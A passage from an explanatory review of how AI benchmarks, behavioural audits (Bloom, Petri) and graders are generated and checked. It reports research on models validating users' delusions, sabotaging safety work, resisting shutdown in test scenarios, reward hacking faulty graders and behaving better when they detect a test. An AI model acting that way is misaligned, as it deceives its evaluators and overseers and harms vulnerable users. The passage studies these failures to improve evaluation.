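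Automatic checks and a judge model removed 10.7% of the questions as broken. The rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. These figures are not directly comparable with the human-checked error rates above, because they include formatting faults and depend on the judge model detecting wrong answers.

Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the other questions. Questions written by GPT-5 mini had the highest discrimination, at 0.301, and those written by Qwen3-Next had the lowest, at 0.189. They conclude that models that write more broken questions also write less informative ones, based on a correlation of −0.62. But that correlation covers only six models, and the published figures give −0.15 when GPT-5 mini is left out. The correlation between how well a model answers questions and how well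 it writes them is also modest, at 0.37.

How well the generated questions preserved the established ranking of the models varied sharply between subjects and languages. That ranking came either from the original benchmark or from pooled results on the generated questions, and only comparisons with the original benchmark are evidence about agreement with human-written tests. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison for a narrower task, sorting documents by subject. Software that sorted generated documents well also tended to sort passages from real books and library catalogue records well, but its scores on the generated and real texts differed.

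Other studies found generated questions easier than human-written ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) generated new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions often met the original guidelines at a fraction of the cost, but they were less challenging for models than the originals. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported that models scored 5.7% higher on average on generated sets than on existing benchmarks, and that real data was harder, especially for small models.

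However, the questions in AutoBencher and in Xiong and colleagues' benchmarks were mostly harder than the human-written ones. AutoBencher chooses topics using difficulty measured on actual test takers, which seems to be more reliable than simply asking a model for a hard question. Even measured difficulty can mislead when a model takes a test it wrote. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a test about indirect and playful Chinese comments, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 89.8% of its own questions correctly but only 59.7% of those written by other models.

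Demanding questions also need far more human checking than simple factual ones. For *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test about very long documents, 194 experts reviewed the model-written questions, answered them again and marked the pages that supported each answer. Of the 3,550 questions, 2,104 (59.3%) passed. The developers then removed the easier ones, leaving 1,519.

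## Generating scenarios that test a model's behaviour

To test whether a model encourages a user's delusions over a whole conversation, researchers need scenarios in which the user reacts to each reply, and these take a long time to write by hand. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses a model to write the scenarios, run them and score the results. They used it to test 16 models for four kinds of behaviour, and took only a few days to design and generate all four tests.

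### From a description to a rate

Bloom works from a seed, a configuration file that describes the behaviour and sets the models and options. One of the four tests is for delusional sycophancy, in which a model "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs". Simplified, its seed looks like this:

```
behaviour:         delusional sycophancy, with its definition
examples:          two real cases of health-related sycophancy
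scenarios:         100
turns:             5
target reasoning:  none
model for all four stages:  Claude Opus 4.1
```

In the understanding stage, Claude Opus 4.1 reads the definition and the examples, then explains how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this explanation, which keeps them on topic and makes the model less likely to refuse.

Ideation produces scenarios that each specify the situation, the user, the target model's standing instructions, and an example of how the behaviour might appear. For example, Gupta and colleagues mention a user who believes they have a telepathic connection with their pet.

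In the rollout stage, a model called the auditor talks to the target as the pet owner, adapting each message to the target's last reply. If the target answers that telepathy has no scientific basis, the auditor might describe a day when the dog seemed to obey a thought. In scenarios with tools, the auditor also makes up the tools' outputs. The conversation ends after five turns, or sooner if the auditor judges that it has drawn out the behaviour.

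In the judgment stage, a judge reads each transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the conversation was. Another model call then summarizes the whole set.

The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. A model whose conversations all score 6 has a rate of zero, so Bloom can also report the average score.

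Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model. In the results Anthropic published with the tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a delusional sycophancy rate of 88%, most GPT models had rates between 9% and 52%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0%. With 300 conversations, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points from chance alone, and a model that gives in about once in a hundred such conversations could still have a measured rate of 0%.

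### Checking a rate that nobody knows

What a rate of 88% means depends on the scenarios. Let p(s) be the probability that the model shows the behaviour in scenario s, and g(s) the share of that scenario among those Bloom generates. The elicitation rate estimates

E = Σ g(s) · p(s)

To get the rate in real use, replace g(s) in the same formula with u(s), the share of real conversations that involve situation s. Suppose a model goes along with 40% of deluded users, and one conversation in a thousand involves such a user. Bloom would report about 40%, while the rate across all real conversations would be 0.04%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly warns that absolute scores from Petri, a related tool, depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour. That number is largely arbitrary, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

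Since nobody knew the true rates, Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could detect a difference they had created themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 an instruction, hidden from the auditor and the judge, to behave in an odd way, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this for ten traits, with 50 conversations per model and three repetitions.

Bloom distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the ten traits. For example, the rate of defending the dignity of inanimate objects was almost zero in the unaltered model and around 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, with rates of about 65% for the unaltered model and 57% for the altered one when Bloom had example transcripts. Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and concluded that the unaltered model does promote itself that often. This is plausible,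 but they reached that conclusion after seeing the result.

The experiment is good evidence that Bloom can find a large difference between two models. It is weaker evidence about tendencies that arise in training, because the altered model's instructions and Bloom's tests were based on the same description of the behaviour. A natural tendency may be subtler, or appear in situations the description does not suggest. The experiment also does not validate the rates. The model instructed to defer to mistaken users had a rate of only about 45%. It may not have followed its instructions in the other conversations, or the scenarios may have given it too little opportunity to defer.

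To test how well models judge transcripts, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores from 11 models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. GPT-5 reached only 0.47. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying the mistakes of the two leading models, which probably helped those two models. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models judge delusional sycophancy in particular.

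A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. If people score four transcripts 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the judge scores them 7, 8, 9 and 10, the correlation is perfect, but the rate is 50% by the human scores and 100% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups.

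Rare behaviours are harder to measure, because a few false alarms can account for the entire measured rate. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for models that sabotage safety research. Their judge flagged a small share of conversations, and every flagged conversation that people checked was a false alarm.

### How the generator changes the result

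Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Giving the models two example questions, one from each side, made their questions more charged in both directions, while giving them web search made their questions mostly neutral. A model might answer neutral policy questions evenly but show a bias when a user asks its opinion in heated terms, so two developers with the same definition of bias could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they test it with different questions.

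The choice of auditor matters as much. Gupta and colleagues took scenarios that Opus 4.1 had written for three of the altered models and had four different auditors run them, with the same judge throughout. One trait was a tendency to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. The altered and unaltered models differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 was the auditor, and by about 6 with the other auditors. A developer who had used only GPT-5 would have seen little sign of a trait that the researchers had deliberately added. Gupta and colleagues did have the impression, however, that GPT-5 was the best auditor at simulating technical environments such as coding.

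Rankings of models are more stable than rates, but they still vary with Bloom's settings. For self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally, Bloom reproduced the order of four Claude models from an earlier Anthropic evaluation. Bloom had examples that copied that evaluation's format, so the agreement is not very surprising. The researchers then varied Bloom's settings and used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the rankings agreed. W was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths, and 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort for Bloom's own models. Chance could explain the last result (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three varied.

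### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices may behave better than it would with a real user, which makes the elicitation rate too low. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. In Bloom's four tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of evaluation awareness. The three Claude models also had rates near zero for delusional sycophancy and sabotage, so some of the best results come from models that may have noticed the test. Those results may still be accurate, since Kimi K2 Thinking had a sycophancy rate of 2% without showing recurring awareness.

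Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two causes of a model's awareness that it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from poor simulation, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or an unrealistic user, while task-driven awareness comes from the situation itself. For example, a model that learns it is about to be shut down and finds that it can edit the shutdown script has reason to suspect a test, however good the simulation is. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion need not make a test misleading, because the same situation would raise the same suspicion in real use.

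In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real conversations and asked which one came from a test. It tended to pick the ones with harmful requests. But when Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests themselves, they mentioned the possibility of a test only about 1% of the time.

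### Petri 2.0

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, explores more broadly than Bloom. Its seed is a short instruction for one scenario, the auditor can go back and try another approach, and the judge scores many kinds of behaviour at once. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Version 2.0, from January 2026, added two measures against environment-driven awareness. A realism classifier, itself a prompted model, checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be redone. The researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, removing assurances that nobody was watching, and moving opportunities to misbehave to later in the conversation.

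Anthropic tested the changes on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the new seeds alone lowered evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with a 47.3% reduction, a model that had noticed the test in 20% of conversations would still notice it in about 10.5%. The figures count only awareness that the model put into words. The researchers had used the same measure to revise the scenarios, and they had no concrete evidence about unexpressed awareness.

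Rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several took unprompted drastic action less often. The likely reason, based on the researchers' reading of the transcripts, is that some models never noticed the planted opportunities, which now came later and among ordinary material. A more realistic scenario can therefore lower the elicitation rate without the model being any safer.

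Anthropic has since donated Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* announces a third version that incorporates Bloom. According to Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Petri Bloom*, the judge scores every conversation for evaluation awareness and realism, but the realism filter is off by default.

### Comparing generated scenarios with real conversations

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so researchers also measure whether it can tell generated transcripts from real ones when asked. Kissane and colleagues use the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown one generated and one real transcript picks the generated one as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell them apart.

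The win rate for a set of coding scenarios was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In each scenario, the target was told to fix a bug without editing the tests, which included one that no honest solution could pass. The target did not cheat significantly more or less often when the auditor had the real materials, which suggests that the artificial version had not distorted this result much. However, Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a conversation is real.

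The same materials barely helped in a scenario about resisting shutdown, where the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials brought it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit for sycophancy. A tool that wrote more lifelike user messages for the auditor did not make the full conversations harder to tell from real ones, because the subject matter was still harmful and the conversations still developed unnaturally. An auditor that plays a deluded pet owner would probably have the same problem.

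The win rate is an unreliable measure of realism. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* (Menon and Aranguri, 2026) found that judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Swapping the order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points when Claude Opus 4.5 was. Even with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave generated transcripts win rates of 28% to 45%, although it scored every one of them below every real transcript when it rated transcripts one at a time. Kissane's 32.8% win rate also came from Sonnet 4.5 as judge. The improvement over 4.6% is probably real, since the same judge produced both figures, but 32.8% may greatly overstate how closely the scenarios resembled real use.

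In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target model criticize the auditor's messages. For each message, the auditor writes four drafts. The copy explains what makes each draft look like a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy keeps the more realistic version. After two rounds, the four drafts are compared in pairs, and the winner goes into the conversation.

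| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | After criticism | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The target model also judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rate, and this favours a method that chooses messages using the target's own preferences. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* mentions that early experiments with other judges also showed gains.

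The last column does not isolate the effect of awareness, because the scenarios also became longer and more gradual, with less blatant requests. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, which it had refused when asked openly. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the original scenarios consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the realistic scenarios never created the conditions for such steps. GPT-5.5's scenarios also drifted furthest from their instructions, with the score for following the original seed falling from 0.88 to 0.73.

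To remove the influence of unusual tasks, researchers can have the auditor re-create ordinary ones. Souly and colleagues did this with coding sessions from their own institute, using a close imitation of the real coding tool. The best model they tested picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues later re-created 50 real coding sessions for newer models. With the best single simulation method, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked out the simulation more than 80% of the time. The two studies used different sessions and simulations, but the results are consistent with the concern that better models need better simulations.

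Test results can also depend on how the model is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* examined 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some through the API, which automated tests use, and some through the ordinary chat interface, and found large differences between the two. Bloom's delusional sycophancy rates come from the API, so they may not apply to the chat product.

### Starting from real conversations

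*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses real conversations instead of written scenarios. The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. In the notation above, they sampled situations from u(s) rather than from a generator's g(s).

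The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The conventional tests included exam questions and coding benchmarks as well as behavioural scenarios, and the model often relied on obvious clues such as an exam format. Awareness of being tested in the re-run conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use on all three measures the researchers tried.

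This approach produces a forecast that developers can check after release. Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three GPT-5 models and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, counting only the categories for which both methods made predictions. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecast for one behaviour, using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product.

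Few outsiders have access to recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate. More seriously, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and a new model may have abilities that were never used in old conversations. Williams and colleagues still recommend tests designed to provoke such failures.

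## Generated graders and the errors they make

Every test and training environment described so far needs a grader, and a model can write the grader as well as the task. The usual kinds are a reference answer that code compares with the submitted one, unit tests that run a submitted program on chosen inputs, a check on the final state of a database, and a rubric, which lists criteria for a judge model to apply. A false acceptance happens when a grader passes incorrect work, and a false rejection happens when it fails correct work. The table gives made-up examples for an airline.

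| Grader | Example | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The fare is "$212" | "212 dollars" | $212 from a wrong calculation |
| Unit tests | Three calls to a flight-search program | A working program whose function has another name | A program that works only for the three tested dates |
| Final-state check | A booking on flight 212 | A booking on an equally cheap flight | The right booking, made without the customer's consent |
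| Rubric | "The agent confirms the price first" | A confirmation in unusual words | A false claim to have confirmed it |

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write graders for τ²-bench and found cases of both errors. In one task, a silver member wants to book a basic-economy round trip with all her free bags, and the airline's policy gives her one. The agent that wrote the grader had not seen the policy and assumed that basic economy includes no free bags, so its grader rejected a correct booking with one bag. In a banking task, the agent being graded must record that it has verified the customer's identity. When the researchers deleted that step from a correct attempt, another generated grader still accepted the attempt because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation.

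The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong attempts that a grader accepts, and the false rejection rate, r, is the share of right attempts that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected these rates from 58 studies. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model on the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Judges can also be easy to fool. GPT-4o accepted responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 14.6% of the time on average, and Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time.

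### Why hard tasks need a stricter grader

Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones. If p is the share of attempts that are right, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p]

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts at an easier task and 1,000 at a harder one.

| Right attempts | Right and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Share of rewards that are wrong |
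|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The grader is the same in both rows. On the harder task, there are so many wrong attempts that the 5% the grader accepts outnumber the right ones. False rejections have little effect on the share of rewards that go to wrong attempts. If the grader accepted every right attempt, that share would still be 71% on the harder task.

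People who build training environments want tasks close to the lower row. Several told Barber and Denain they look for a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a student learns nothing from a task it never passes. But with the grader above, an unsolvable task would have a pass rate of 5% and, if the errors were independent, a 96% chance of at least one pass in 64 attempts. When only 2% of attempts are correct, the false acceptance rate has to be no higher than about 0.2% for nine in ten rewards to go to correct attempts.

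The harm from wrong rewards depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the student would copy the 49 wrong attempts along with the 18 right ones. Reinforcement learning is less affected if the errors are random, because a right attempt still receives 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so the updates favour right attempts. Gupta and Joshi use the difference, J = 1 − a − r, to measure how much of the learning signal remains, and here it is 0.85. In one experiment they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the training questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

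Real graders, however, make systematic errors. As *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a test suite that misses a mistake in a program will miss it on every attempt. A student can therefore learn to repeat the mistake.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. It can begin by accident, when a student produces something that the grader wrongly accepts. Training then makes the student more likely to produce it again. If that is the only attempt in a group of eight to pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each passing attempt when two pass. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made an arithmetic grader accept wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The student's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When the trigger worked only half the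 time, the student did not learn to use it.

Faulty graders do not always have this effect. Gupta and Joshi also report that incomplete tests for short Python exercises inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with deliberately faulty graders. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these graders very slowly unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the tests did not cover.

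Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that developers nevertheless take the problem very seriously. They spoke or corresponded with 18 people at environment startups, newer AI companies and leading laboratories. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One interviewee gave the example of a coding agent that looks up the solution online or finds it in a later version of the repository. Another said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

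A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a faulty one can waste the computing spent on it during training as well, which the company Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task. Interviewees also complained about copies of real websites. One researcher said that everyone has a model "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". The interviews contain no error rates, but *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found that 500 generated websites had an average of 12.4 defects each before repair, including 4.9 that blocked a task.

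### Graders written by people

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to write good graders, even with expert review. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a reported problem in a public code repository. The grader is a set of hidden tests, including those that accompanied the human fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and dropping the faulty ones.

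OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asked for type hints in a diagram tool, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A correct fix with any other name failed.
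- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description did not request. One human fix had solved three problems with a mathematical function, and the task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 tasks would be faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

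The same faults affect training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks with human-written tests. A small model attempted each task eight times. Among the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved sometimes. Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Simply replacing the never-solved tasks did not produce this gain, which suggests that requiring a minimum pass rate is a poor substitute for checking the grader.

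The audit also found that at least 26.1% of the distinct patches (proposed code changes) that passed were wrong. The share was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty. If the false acceptance rate had been the same for every task, the share would have risen steeply with difficulty, as in the calculation above. Error rates evidently differ from task to task, so the calculation illustrates a risk with hard tasks but cannot be used to predict the share of passing patches that are wrong in a particular collection.

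### Graders written by models

Generated graders mostly err by rejecting correct work, while reward hacking exploits graders that accept wrong work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write graders for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a command line. They ran the model inside several coding agents, some with extra guidance on how to write graders. Depending on the set-up, the graders accepted only 30% to 52% of the reference solutions. They did better with wrong work, rejecting 64% to 100% of attempts that did nothing and 63% to 94% of solutions the researchers had cut short or corrupted.

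Some graders never ran, and the researchers counted a missing verdict as an error. Missing verdicts explain little of the result for their own system, Veritas, which left only 7 of 189 attempts without a verdict and accepted 45% of the reference solutions. However, they ran each set-up only once, and 33 tasks is a small sample.

*VerifierBench* found a similar pattern with 19 models and 222 tasks. Most false rejections in the analysed records came from graders that accepted none of the tested solutions. Such a grader is useless even though its false acceptance rate is zero, so that rate means little without the false rejection rate.

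Repairing a lenient grader can make it too strict. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the reference fix. Their bugs included a wrong import path and a check that required the reverse of a function's documented behaviour. Rajan also used a model to judge whether the tests blocked the wrong patches. Of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 were wrong.

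Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that human-made graders err more often by accepting wrong work than by rejecting correct work. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks, a model audited 82 graders. Of the suspected faults that remained after a second model's review, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One grader for a medical-style survival analysis passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. OpenAI's audit suggests the opposite about human-made graders, but it examined tasks that a model had failed, where false rejections are most likely to appear.

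Generated graders can be accurate when the property they check is narrow. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that check whether a mathematical object disproves a false theorem. One researcher judged 177 answers by hand and agreed with 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. The researchers had kept only problems for which Gemini's own example passed its grader, which removes graders that accept nothing. They report the two wrong acceptances as a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but this is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share could be much higher for the same grader with a weaker student, as the calculation above shows.

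### Ways to check a grader

In a blind solve, someone who did not write the task attempts it from the instruction alone. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task that the student never passes unless another annotator had solved it blind. A blind solve helps distinguish a hard task from an impossible one, whereas a solve check with a model may discard both. It can also expose hidden requirements, such as the name `get_annotation`, which an engineer working from the description would have had no reason to choose.

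Blind solves can reveal faults that automatic checks miss. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, simple rule-based repairs slightly raised the share of tasks with a workable sequence of steps, but the share that people could complete fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. After the full repair process, people completed 91.4%. One successful solve does not show that the grader accepts other correct solutions. To test this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues had models write alternative fixes that followed the description but differed from the reference in a suspicious detail. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected at least one fix that the models judged reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious test requirements and agreed in 33 cases that neither the description nor the code settled the detail.

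Control submissions are attempts already known to be right or wrong. A developer runs them through the grader to measure how often it rejects right attempts and accepts wrong ones. Programming contests provide many such submissions. *CodeContests+* (2025) used 1.72 million labelled submissions to check generated tests for 10,166 problems. Most agent tasks have no such archive, but a developer can make controls from a reference solution. For the flight booking, a grader should accept the correct booking with or without an extra, harmless search. It should reject an attempt that does nothing and a booking with one bag too few.

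Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran controls like these on the official graders for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. The graders for 89 tasks scored every control correctly. For 33 tasks, the grader accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. For 23 of the other 24, the grader gave full marks to an attempt that did nothing, as also happened on some of the original τ-bench tasks.

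If a grader rejects all of n independent wrong controls, we can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below 3/n. Sixty controls are therefore enough to show a rate below 5%, but showing the 0.2% needed for the harder task takes about 1,500. The controls should also come from someone other than the grader's author. *VerifierBench* found that models test their graders on solutions that share the graders' mistaken assumptions. The agent that assumed there were zero free bags, for example, would probably have tested its grader with a booking that had none.

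Reading trajectories can catch errors that nobody thought to test for. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes doing this every one to three days during training, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions per round across 147 environments. Programs searched for agents that opened the grader's files or used version control to reach later code. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns some reward. The developers rebuilt the submitted work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did.

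Reading failed attempts can also reveal faulty tasks. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a model compared each task's description with its tests and reference fix, which led to 161 tasks being flagged. Another model then read failed attempts and judged whether the agent or the task was to blame, which added 39 more. In total, the developers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the repaired benchmark's tasks, once seeing only what the agent sees and once with the tests visible. The model found a way to pass 23 of them with a wrong patch. One patch added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two that appeared in the tests.

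## Why a generated test favours the model that wrote it

Self-bias is the advantage a model has over other models on a test it wrote. Suppose GPT-4o writes a set of flight-booking tasks. It will tend to choose situations it can handle and phrase the customers' requests as it usually does, so both will be familiar when it takes the test. If it also writes the answer key, it may make the same mistake in the key and in its own answer, and the grader will mark that answer correct. If it grades the answers too, it may prefer those that resemble its own writing.

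### Three tests with three winners

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias in translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the main experiment, each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models know less well than English: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. The prompts varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. Their formula for the self-bias of model i is

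bias_i = θ_ii − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{o≠i} θ_io

where θ_io is the average rank of model i on the test that model o wrote and graded, and n is the number of models. A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
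| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude ranks itself at 1.123, while the other two rank it at 1.564 and 1.782, which average 1.673. Its bias is the difference, 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

Each of the three models ranks first on the test it wrote and graded. Claude ranks first on its own test and last on the other two, so a developer choosing a translation system could pick any of the three models, depending on which test they used. The only exception among individual languages was Gemini's test in Kurdish, where Gemini's self-bias was almost exactly zero.

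The other models are an imperfect standard because they have biases too. Suppose models A, B and C translate equally well. A and B each put themselves first and the other two joint second, while C fairly puts all three joint first. Bias is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the others give it, so C's is 1 − 2 = −1 and A's is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. C therefore looks the most biased, although it is the only fair grader. Part of Claude's −0.550 may arise this way, since Gemini and GPT-4.1 both favoured themselves. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard.

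They also separated writing from grading. To isolate writing, they graded the results with MetricX-QE, a separate model built to score translations. To isolate grading, they had the three models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
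| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, because models that did both were more biased than models that only wrote. The evidence is clear only for Claude. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both, although the texts were different, so the results are not strictly comparable. Grading alone produced more bias than writing alone for every model, so a developer who can use an outside model for only one role should probably use it for grading.

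### Repetitive texts in less familiar languages

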